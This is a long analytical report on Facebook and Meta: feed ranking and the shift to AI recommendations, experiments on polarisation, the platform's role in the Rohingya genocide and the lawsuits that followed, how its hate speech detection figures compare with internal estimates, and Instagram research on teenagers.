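It was reasonable for Zuckerberg to ask about a safety measure's downsides, but odd to measure them by the effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI). His researchers had been reporting for more than a year that people earned MSI points by quarrelling. A successful fix might well have lowered MSI, and under his condition that would have been a reason not to launch it.

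TIME reports that Zuckerberg did approve several proposals at one meeting, including one to demote content according to each user's own feedback. After that meeting, a team dropped its plans against "manufactured virality", in which pages build an audience by reposting what has already gone viral. Stone said that early results on manufactured virality had shown no significant impact and that researchers were free to continue. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, which was close to what Stepanov's team had wanted.

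### From friends' posts to recommended video

MSI had begun to lose its importance well before then. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by that September the company was mixing more video into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer effective at getting people to open the app more often, and that ranking public content worked better. TikTok, a rival app, then took this approach further by picking short videos for its users with little regard to who their friends were. Instagram launched Reels, its own short-video format, in 2020, and Facebook followed a year later.

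A recommendation system has to search far more material than a feed of friends' posts does. It first narrows a huge pool of public videos to a set of candidates, based on what the user and people with similar habits have watched. It then scores the candidates much as the News Feed did, by predicting the user's actions and weighting them, but different actions now count most. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2025 that the three most important signals were how long people watch, how often they like a video and how often they send it to someone. In 2018, when he ran the News Feed, he told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent on it.

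In April 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations made up about 30 percent of posts in the Facebook feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. Federal judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's antitrust case against Meta in November 2025, noting that Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. Posts from a celebrity or news site that someone follows count as neither recommendations nor friends' content.

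The shift has been good for Meta's business. In the third quarter of 2025 people spent over 30 percent more time watching video on Instagram than a year earlier, and time spent on Facebook rose 5 percent, which PPC Land attributes to better AI recommendations. In Meta's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Zuckerberg described the company as "three giant transformers" (large neural networks of the type behind language models) that run Facebook, Instagram and advertising recommendations. He plans to merge them into one. Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise what they see.

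Some of the criticism of the 2018 feed change no longer fits well with how Reels are ranked. A video can now do well because people watch to the end, even if it doesn't start arguments in the comments. Downstream MSI rewarded long reshare chains, which matter less now that software can deliver a post directly to millions of strangers.

The objection that engagement is a poor guide to what people want still applies, perhaps more strongly. In a December 2019 memo quoted by CBS News, a Facebook researcher observed that people who commented to disapprove of a post did not realise the algorithm would show them more of the same. Watch time has the same weakness, since people also watch things they wish they hadn't seen. Creators still have a reason to make whatever the score rewards. Zuckerberg's argument for MSI, that passively watching video is worse for people than talking to friends, also counts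 against Reels.

Facebook had early evidence that its recommendations could lead users to extreme content. In 2019 its researchers set up three test accounts that engaged only with what the algorithms suggested. Within days one posing as an American conservative was getting material about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, while one in India was filled with violent images related to border clashes with Pakistan. Three accounts are too few to show how often this happened to real users. Facebook said the conservative test had helped it decide to remove QAnon from the platform.

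### What experiments show about polarisation

Haugen's preferred remedy was to show posts in chronological order. Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* doubted that this would achieve much, because polarising posts had spread on Twitter and Instagram when both still used that order. Facebook's own objection appeared in an employee's 2018 presentation, which said that use "immediately drops" wherever the company turned ranking off, according to *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin.

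The largest test of the idea on Meta's services took place around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which was run with Meta. A random selection of consenting users got a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and roughly two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political views nor their feelings about the other party became measurably less polarised.

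In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) disputed how far this result applies to Facebook's normal ranking. Facebook had emergency measures in force around the election, and they estimated that views of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24 percent during that time. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less misinformation than usual. The result still stands for those months, but it may make ordinary ranking look safer than it was.

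Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they asked 806 users in early 2023 about the posts that the algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the chronological ones, and 46 percent attacked the other side, compared with 38 percent. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* cites the study as evidence that ranking reinforces negative beliefs about opponents. Users said the algorithm's picks made them feel worse about the other side, but the study did not test whether the feeling lasted. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked,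 which supports the complaint that engagement and preference differ.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. A change of that size normally takes about three years in the United States, according to the paper. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, though ten days is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

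A longer experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026), found a different political effect. It randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either direction.

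Engagement ranking can therefore favour hostile posts, and hostile posts can make people dislike their opponents slightly more, but switching the ranking off for several weeks has not measurably reduced polarisation. These experiments also can't test the Polish party's complaint. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people while publishers and politicians kept writing for everyone else, so any effect of the ranking on what they posted would have reached the treatment and control groups alike.

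## Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began driving the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country's west. It also ran a propaganda campaign against them on Facebook, which many people in Myanmar relied on for news. Activists had warned the company for years that people were using its service to spread hatred of Muslims, and Facebook later admitted that it had done too little. It is much harder to establish how much Facebook worsened the violence.

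### How Facebook became Myanmar's internet

Only 1.1 percent of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' August 2018 investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. The country had begun to open up in 2011 after decades of military rule, and internet access grew quickly once the government let new phone companies compete. By January 2018, about 20 million of its 53 million people were on Facebook, the same number as used the internet. That figure comes from *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights.

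Most phones came with the Facebook app installed. Shopkeepers often set up the account too, and some customers never learned their own passwords. Politicians and government departments had Facebook pages even when they had no website. BSR credited Facebook with introducing millions of people to ideas about democracy and human rights and making officials easier to hold to account. But decades of censorship had left people used to relying on rumour, and many new users struggled to tell news from misinformation.

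### The army's campaign on the ground and online

The Rohingya had suffered persecution long before Facebook arrived. The International Court of Justice, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), reviewed laws that restricted their citizenship, marriages and births, as well as earlier military operations against them.

The army's "clearance operations" came in two waves. The first, from October 2016 to February 2017, forced about 87,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh, according to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026). The second began on 25 August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts. It drove out more than 700,000 people and wholly or partly destroyed some 392 villages. The International Court of Justice found that soldiers had killed thousands of civilians, according to AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says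 top UN court* (2026). Amos's *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026) gives the court's estimate as about 10,000. Myanmar called the operations counter-terrorism. In November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that they were genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for that crime.

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) is a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutors. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages between July and December 2017 and found that they formed a single network with clear ties to the military. Pages in the network often posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other (Dawn, 2024). The army also reportedly used fake accounts and pages about Burmese celebrities (CCDCOE, *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*).

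According to Solomon's summary of the court's findings, the office of the army's commander-in-chief had about 2.9 million followers, and 36 of the 43 pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech in those six months. The posts called the Rohingya animals and a threat to Buddhism, and continued while soldiers were burning villages.

Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the second wave began. IIMM reports that Facebook removed six because it held their owners responsible for human rights violations, and the other 37 because their operators had misrepresented who they were. Facebook can fairly say that the army deceived it about who ran those 37 pages, but anyone who read Burmese could see what was posted on them.

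### Too few people who could read the posts

Reuters found that before 2015, most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook spoke English. In early 2015, the company had two reviewers who spoke Burmese. During 2017, the year of the worst violence, the number of users in Myanmar rose by 29 percent, or roughly 4.5 million people. AdNews' *Facebook 'losing the battle' to combat hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that by August 2018 an outside team of 60 was reviewing Burmese content, about one reviewer for every 330,000 users. Facebook had no staff or office in Myanmar at the time.

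Facebook could easily have afforded more reviewers. It made a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017. If a reviewer cost $30,000 a year (an invented figure), 100 of them would have cost $3 million, or about 0.02 percent of that profit. Facebook also had several years to find and train suitable people, although few companies plan for a country to come online so fast.

Facebook's software did little to fill the gap. A company official told Reuters that its systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script because of the way fonts displayed it. Many phones in Myanmar used a local font called Zawgyi, which stores letters under different codes from Unicode, the international standard. The same insult could therefore appear as two different strings of characters, and a program trained on one could miss the other. According to BSR, users in Myanmar also tended to copy and paste a post instead of pressing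 the share button, so deleting the original would not necessarily remove the copies.

That left Facebook dependent on users to report bad posts, and its reporting system was poor. Human rights activists and researchers say they warned the company for years about hatred of Muslims on its platform. Reuters found that some of them belonged to a private Facebook group with company employees, including its Asia-Pacific policy chief, where they raised many problems with the multi-step process for reporting a post.

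In March 2018, a UN investigator said that Facebook had "turned into a beast". The next month, Zuckerberg told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. In August, Reuters reported that its own search had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. One, from December 2013, urged people to fight the Rohingya as Hitler had fought the Jews. Most of the material was still online in early August.

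These accounts are strong evidence that Facebook expanded in a dangerous place without the staff to run its service safely, despite plenty of warning. They are weaker evidence that its leaders knowingly put profit ahead of Rohingya lives, because none of them describes a meeting at which executives considered hiring more reviewers and refused. The executives may simply have paid little attention to a small and distant market, which would be a different but still serious failing.

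### What Facebook added to the violence

In 2018, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called Facebook's role "significant", according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). The mission did not claim to have measured the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real violence, which it said "must be independently and thoroughly examined". Critics often repeat the finding that Facebook's role was significant, but less often mention this caveat.

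The International Court of Justice treated the army's hate speech, including its use of Facebook, as part of the circumstantial evidence that Myanmar intended genocide. It also found that this hate speech and the long history of discriminatory laws had together created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence". But by fourteen votes to one it rejected the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide, because it was not satisfied that they directly called for genocide or were written with the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya. The court could not judge Facebook because it hears only disputes between states.

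The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook, since it had already driven large numbers of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and again in 1991 and 1992. Soldiers could burn villages on orders alone, so Facebook probably had more influence on civilians, by making them readier to join in or to accept what the army was doing. Nobody has measured this effect, but it would matter a great deal morally even if the number of deaths had been the same.

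Amnesty International concludes that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" hateful posts, and that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm. This is a more serious charge than failing to remove what others had written, because it would mean the company also helped spread the posts to people who would otherwise not have seen them.

Facebook's ranking very likely amplified inflammatory posts to some extent. In 2017 it already ranked posts by predicted engagement, and posts that frighten or enrage people tend to get a lot of it. The 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions (MSI) can't have contributed to the worst of the violence, which happened months earlier. Much of the material could also spread without ranking. A page with 2.9 million followers could reach a huge audience even in a purely chronological feed, and BSR found that rumours also travelled through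 secret groups and private messages.

To tell how much Facebook amplified anti-Rohingya posts rather than just hosting them, researchers would need to know how many views came from its ranking and recommendations and how many from people's own choices. Facebook holds that data. BSR recommended in 2018 that the company research how hate speech spread in Myanmar and act on what it learned.

*Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most analyses of the case look only at posts that attack the Rohingya, although other kinds of content and conduct on Facebook may also have helped to cause violence. It also argues that hateful posts warrant action whether or not anyone can prove their effect. This seems right, so the charge that Facebook neglected to act on such posts does not depend on Amnesty's charge that it amplified them.

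### The admission and the repairs

Facebook published BSR's assessment in November 2018, on the eve of the US midterm elections. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf BSR's conclusion that, before 2018, Facebook had done too little to stop people using its service to "foment division and incite offline violence". Facebook admitted that it had failed to prevent misuse, but did not say that its own ranking had promoted hatred or that the company had caused any of the violence.

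BSR consulted around 60 people and visited Myanmar twice. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR relied partly on information from Facebook and did not examine how well the company carried out its policies. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's report "anodyne" and objected to news reports that had treated it as a confession.

Facebook nevertheless made substantial changes. It hired Burmese speakers and human rights specialists, improved its detection of hate speech and removed senior military officers from the service. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year. The company also preserved data for investigators, including the contents of pages it had taken down.

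A later test suggests that some of the repairs did not work well. The campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing real examples of violent Burmese hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all of them, according to the group's *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide*. The sample is small, but if Facebook's checks had caught half of such advertisements and treated each one independently, the chance of all eight getting through would have been only 1 in 256. The test covered only advertisements, so it is weaker evidence of how Facebook handled ordinary posts.

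Hatred of the Rohingya has since spread to the countries where they took refuge. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge in online hate against them in Southeast Asia and says social media companies have reduced their moderation. Amnesty says Meta has not provided survivors with an effective remedy, despite admitting part of the blame.

### Ethiopia as a test of the lesson

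Ethiopia's civil war began in November 2020, two years after Facebook's admission. In late 2021, gunmen shot dead a chemistry professor outside his home in the northern town of Bahir Dar. His son, Abrham Meareg, alleges that for weeks beforehand Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts that called for the professor's murder and included his photograph and home address. Meareg says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it did nothing. He sued in Kenya in 2022, but no court had heard the case nearly four years later, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

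If Meareg is right, Facebook repeated in Ethiopia one of its worst failures from Myanmar, where people who saw the danger could not get it to act. But the allegations are still untested and concern one killing, so they cannot show how well the company handled reports in Ethiopia overall. Facebook had learned something from Myanmar, since the ranking changes it was making by 2020 also covered Ethiopia, but such changes do not help someone who needs a particular post taken down.

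### The Rohingya lawsuits

Rohingya refugees sued Facebook in late 2021 for at least $150 billion. They alleged that the company had arranged for phones in Myanmar to come with its app, that its ranking rewarded hateful posts, and that users could write in Burmese but report posts only through an English interface. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had filed it too late.

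In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, choosing which posts to show people counts as publishing, even if nobody asked to see them. The court therefore did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether Facebook had contributed to the violence.

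All three judges wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the court's precedents had extended Section 230 too far. Two of them urged the full court to reconsider whether the law should protect recommendations.

The plaintiffs may also have lost their most promising argument by neglecting it. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 does not necessarily block a claim about a faulty system for reporting posts. But the Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned Facebook's English-only reporting tool only once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that the plaintiffs had forfeited the point. On 3 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 did not block a similar claim about reporting sex trafficking on Instagram.

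The plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear their case. In June, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported that Meta opposed the request, arguing that the court's reading of Section 230 needs no revision. The November decision still cited the April ruling as good law.

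## What Meta said its moderation AI caught and what its own staff estimated

In October 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook's software was finding about 94 percent of the hate speech the company took down. In internal documents from 2019 and 2021, Facebook's staff estimated that the company acted on 5 percent or less of the hate speech on the service. Both figures can be right because they are percentages of different totals.

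### How the software decides

Facebook looks for hate speech with classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort posts into categories. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a memo from Haugen's disclosures in which an employee said the usual method is to collect a hundred thousand pieces of content, pay people to label each one as hateful or not, and train a classifier on the results. The classifier then scores every new post for how likely it is to break the rules, and the company sets thresholds that determine what happens to the post.

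1. If the score is very high, the software deletes the post.
2. If the score is lower but still suspicious, the software may show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.
3. If the score is low, the post stays up unless a user reports it and Facebook agrees that it breaks the rules.

Meta will make mistakes wherever it sets the threshold for deletion. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000,000 hateful posts among billions of harmless ones.

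| Threshold for deletion | Hateful posts deleted | Harmless posts deleted | Precision (share of deletions that are correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38,800 | 2,000 | 95% |
| Low | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 25% |

With the low threshold, the software catches half of the hate speech but deletes three harmless posts for every hateful one. Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, defended a high threshold for this reason in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He argued that a lower threshold would hurt the people Facebook was trying to protect, such as those describing or condemning hate speech they had experienced. The employee who wrote the memo saw a drawback to the high threshold, writing that automatic deletion at 95 percent precision was "just never going to make much of a dent".

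In 2020, Facebook's systems rated Donald Trump's post "When the looting starts, the shooting starts" as almost 90 percent certain to break the rules on violence, according to a Bloomberg article in Daily Maverick. That score was normally enough for automatic removal, but people at the company made the decision for Trump and many other public figures, and the post stayed up.

### Three measures of the same system

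Facebook and its critics have used three different measures of how well this works:

Proactive rate = violating posts acted on that Facebook found before any user reported them ÷ all violating posts acted on

Action rate = violating posts acted on ÷ all violating posts on the service

Prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Suppose that Facebook removes 40,000 of the 1,000,000 hateful posts, and that its software found 38,800 of those before anyone reported them.

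Proactive rate: 38,800 ÷ 40,000 = 97%

Action rate: 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4%

Both are true because the proactive rate leaves out the 960,000 hateful posts that stayed up. The rate can even rise as moderation gets worse. If users gave up reporting posts, Facebook would remove 1,200 fewer posts and its proactive rate would rise to 100 percent. Users sometimes have reason to give up. According to the NZ Herald, an internal study of Afghanistan found that Facebook had mistranslated even the pages explaining how to report hate speech.

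Prevalence depends on views, so the number of posts is not enough to calculate it. If people saw hateful posts 500 million times in a trillion views of all content, prevalence would be 0.05 percent.

### What Zuckerberg told Congress

Zuckerberg cited the proactive rate to Congress in April 2018, telling the Senate that software flagged 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content "that we take down". The next day he told the House that Facebook's systems could take down 99 percent of such content "in our system". Kissane calls the second version a lie. It may have been a slip, since Zuckerberg had stated the figure correctly the day before, but it presented a share of removals as a share of all such content on Facebook.

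*Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*, published by Senator Jacky Rosen's office, shows that he mixed the two again in October 2020. He said Facebook had gone from proactively finding and removing "about 20% of the hate speech on the service" to proactively finding about 94 percent of "the hate speech we end up taking down". The earlier figure was almost certainly a share of removals too, because Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6 percent when the company began reporting that rate. A listener could reasonably have concluded that Facebook used to catch a fifth of all hate speech and now caught nearly all of it.

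At a House hearing in March 2021, a congressman asked Zuckerberg what Facebook had done to increase its capacity to review posts. He answered that an AI, "not a person", handled more than 95 percent of the hate speech Facebook took down, Business Insider reported. This overstated what the software did alone. The proactive rate counts every removed post that Facebook found before users reported it, even if a person made the final decision. Zuckerberg explained at the same hearing that people reviewed the posts the AI could not settle, according to the House transcript. In his more careful written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2021), he reported that Facebook had removed about 12 million pieces of hate speech from its Groups in a year and had found 87 percent of them proactively.

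Journalists often misread the figure in Facebook's favour. Kissane quotes four outlets that did so in 2020, including Ars Technica, which reported that algorithms caught about 95 percent of the hate speech on Facebook. Some critical coverage misstated it in a different way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), carrying a Washington Post investigation, wrote that Zuckerberg had testified that Facebook removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds.

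According to AdExchanger, Guy Rosen told reporters in 2020 that the 95 percent was a share of what Facebook had removed, and he acknowledged that the real question was what it had missed.

### What the staff estimated, and how

In September 2019, an employee wrote that Facebook acted on about 2 percent of the hate speech on the platform and would struggle to get beyond 10 to 20 percent without a major change of strategy, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Struggles to Stop Hate Speech and Will Continue to Do so*. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 document that put the action rate at "as little as 3-5%" for hate speech and about 0.6 percent for violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it". CNN (2021) reports that the rates were low because there was too much content for human reviewers and algorithms had trouble with posts whose meaning depends on context.

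Nobody can count every hateful post, so a company has to estimate the total from a sample. It picks posts at random, has people label them, and scales up the result. If 1 in 1,000 sampled posts is hateful and users have published a billion posts, about a million are hateful. The company can then compare that total with the number it removed. Kissane says platforms make their estimates roughly this way, but the excerpts she quotes contain no sample sizes or margins of error. In one excerpt, the writer called the figure of under 5 percent "optimistic" and said earlier, more rigorous versions had come closer to 3 percent.

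A document on a "minimum integrity holdout" gave another estimate of about 3 percent for many combinations of language and country. In a holdout, a company withholds a feature from some users and compares them with everyone else. This one presumably measured how much Facebook's safety systems changed what people saw, so the estimate would be partly independent of the counts of deleted posts.

These figures are rough. The 2019 author was citing other people's estimates, so some of the documents may repeat the same calculation. The authors were also arguing for a change of strategy, which gave them a reason to choose stark numbers. The estimates may not all count posts, since OODA Loop, summarising the Wall Street Journal's article, describes the 3 to 5 percent as a share of the views of hate speech. But even if the highest estimate, 5 percent, were five times too low, Facebook would still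 have been leaving up three quarters of the hate speech.

Facebook took down 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, according to its *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* (2021). If that was 3 to 5 percent of the total, as staff estimated, users posted about 540 million to 900 million pieces in those three months.

### Facebook's reply

Rosen responded to the leak in October 2021 but did not give a different action rate. He argued that removals were the wrong thing to count, because Facebook also demoted posts that were probably hateful and stopped recommending groups and pages that often shared them. He said the important measure was how much hate speech people saw, and that its prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05 percent of views. He also wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

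Much of Rosen's argument is right. Facebook prevents most of the harm from a hateful post if it pushes the post so far down the feed that nobody sees it, though a count of deletions would record a failure. The argument also predates the leak. Facebook (2019) had compared measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air, and Zuckerberg asked the Senate in October 2020 to judge companies by how many people see harmful content. Facebook first published that figure for hate speech the following month, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), which put prevalence at 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

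The first figure covered the months before a US election, when hate speech may have been unusually common, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway. But prevalence kept falling, and Cox (2022), testifying to the Senate for Meta, put it at about 0.02 percent.

Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, objected that the internal figure of 5 percent or less covered only automatic removals and left out posts that Facebook demoted or took down after human review. This could explain part of the gap, but Facebook declined to say what share of hate speech it demoted. His account also fits poorly with a line in the memo that gave the figure of under 5 percent: "we miss 95% of violating hate speech".

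### What prevalence leaves out

Even a tiny percentage of Facebook's views amounts to a lot of hate speech. Fortune (2020) reported that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated from the first prevalence figure that people could be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion times a week. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* more recently estimated five or six views per user per year. For 3 billion users that makes 15 to 18 billion a year, although the institute gives a total of 5.8 billion. Prevalence has fallen since the ADL's calculation, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between the two estimates. Outsiders evidently can't turn the percentage into a reliable count without knowing how much content people view in total.

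Prevalence is an average, so it also doesn't show how exposure to hate speech varies among users. If 1 percent of users saw all of it, a prevalence of 0.05 percent would mean that 5 percent of what those users saw was hateful. The ADL has pointed out that algorithms can show more hate speech to people who already look for it. Facebook replied to Fortune that no one should use prevalence to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That warning is sensible, but it also makes the number less reassuring.

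Prevalence also gives every view the same weight. A view of a crude insult counts as much as a view of a call to kill a named person, even though the call to kill can lead to a death after very few views. Facebook's staff knew that severity mattered. In 2019 they asked more than 10,000 users to rate the harm of 75 examples of hate speech, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Institute of the Black World 21st Century.

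Facebook itself draws the sample, has reviewers label it and publishes the result. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and says that two people may check a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Accuracy matters a great deal when violations are this rare. If reviewers wrongly marked just 1 in 2,000 harmless views as hateful, that error alone would produce a prevalence of 0.05 percent, while missing half of the real hate speech would roughly halve the figure. Rosen wrote that outside experts had broadly endorsed the method and that the accounting firm EY would audit the numbers. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found prevalence figures only from Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and found Facebook's exact method unclear. Meta now plans to use AI in the measurement as well, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

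### Hate speech in other languages

A worldwide average is least informative about countries with few users. Afghanistan had 5 million of Facebook's 2.9 billion users. Even if hate speech made up 1 percent of what Afghan users saw, twenty times the worldwide rate in 2021, it would add less than 0.002 percentage points to that rate, assuming they viewed as much content as the average user. Facebook estimated internally that it took action on 0.23 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan.

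The software was weaker in many languages because Facebook had invested less in them. Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook operated in 150 languages, but Bloomberg reported that seven accounted for nearly 60 percent of the time spent on training for hate speech, and English alone for a quarter. India is one of Facebook's largest markets. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes a document in which staff described posts that compared Muslims to pigs and dogs, and wrote that the lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers meant "much of this content is never flagged or actioned".

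Facebook made progress in some large languages, and credited better detection in Spanish and Arabic for much of the rise in removals in late 2020. But it kept quoting the proactive rate where that rate was least informative. When Global Witness found in 2021 that Facebook was recommending pages with violent content in Myanmar, the company replied that it proactively detected 99 percent of the hate speech it removed there. That figure didn't include the hate speech Facebook failed to remove, which people needed to know about in a country where the company had admitted doing too little.

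### False, misleading or fair

Facebook stated its prevalence figures fairly and explained what they measured. The leaked estimates are consistent with those figures, because a company can miss most hateful posts even when those posts make up a tiny share of all views.

The proactive rate was accurate when Facebook stated it carefully, but misleading as evidence that the company had hate speech under control. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, judged the public and internal figures "not technically contradictory" but considered them part of a long-standing strategy of obfuscation. Facebook had a motive to obfuscate. Months before the leak, the law professor Eric Goldman told Fortune (2021) that platforms gain from overstating what their technology can do if this helps to deflect regulation. But Facebook also published the prevalence of hate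 speech and told reporters that the proactive rate did not show how much it missed, which a company determined to hide its misses would be unlikely to do.

Two of Zuckerberg's statements to Congress, about 99 percent of terrorist content "in our system" and 20 percent of hate speech "on the service", went further and were wrong as worded. Both made Facebook's software sound better than the evidence allowed, though neither proves that he meant to deceive. By the time he made the second statement, an employee had already estimated the action rate at about 2 percent. Facebook could have prevented most of the confusion by publishing its estimated action rate next to the proactive rate.

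## What internal and outside research shows about harm to teenagers

The best-known figure about Instagram and teenagers comes from a 2019 slide by Facebook's researchers, which The Wall Street Journal (2021) revealed: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure is a share of the girls who had already said they had a body image problem, not of all teen girls, and fewer than 150 girls answered the question.

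Research on Meta and teenagers covers two kinds of harm. Contact harm happens when someone uses the service to reach a child, for instance to ask for sexual pictures. The product's role is easy to trace because the message goes through it. Diffuse harm is a gradual worsening of mental health from using an app, and scientists still disagree about how much of it there is.

### The body image studies of 2019 and 2020

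Facebook's staff presented two relevant studies in the autumn of 2019. For the one presented in October, they held focus groups with 40 American and British teenagers who were already struggling with problems such as low mood or poor self-esteem, and surveyed about 2,600 others. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Facebook later stressed that, in the same study, eight in ten American teenagers said Instagram made them feel better or made no difference.

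The survey also asked teenagers who had recently had suicidal thoughts whether the thoughts had started on Instagram. The Journal reported that 13 percent of the British teenagers in this group and 6 percent of the Americans said yes. Facebook's head of research replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that this was about 1 percent of everyone surveyed, or some 26 teenagers. Both sets of figures can be right, because the Journal's percentages count only teenagers who had recently had suicidal thoughts.

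The "one in three" slide came from the November study, which covered users aged 13 and over in six countries and worked like this:

1. Each person answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about problems in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or poor body image. The problems could have happened anywhere, not just on Instagram.
2. If someone said yes to any of them, the software chose one of those problems for follow-up questions.
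3. One follow-up asked whether Instagram had made the problem better or worse, or had had no impact.

Raychoudhury published some of the results for teenage girls. The table adds the two "worse" figures she left out, which follow by subtraction.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
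| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Body image was the only one of 12 problems for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". The 32.5 percent is about 49 of the 150 girls who answered, and the margin of error from chance alone is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Facebook also pointed out, in notes it added to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, that it had not adjusted the sample to represent Instagram's users and that people can't reliably judge how an app affects them.

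These objections are sound, but they apply equally to Facebook's claims that Instagram helps teenagers, which rest on the same self-reports. Raychoudhury nonetheless used those self-reports to argue that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling". She also wrote that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" as likely to say Instagram improved how they felt about their lives as to say it made them feel worse, although her American figures, 346 against 137, give a ratio of 2.5.

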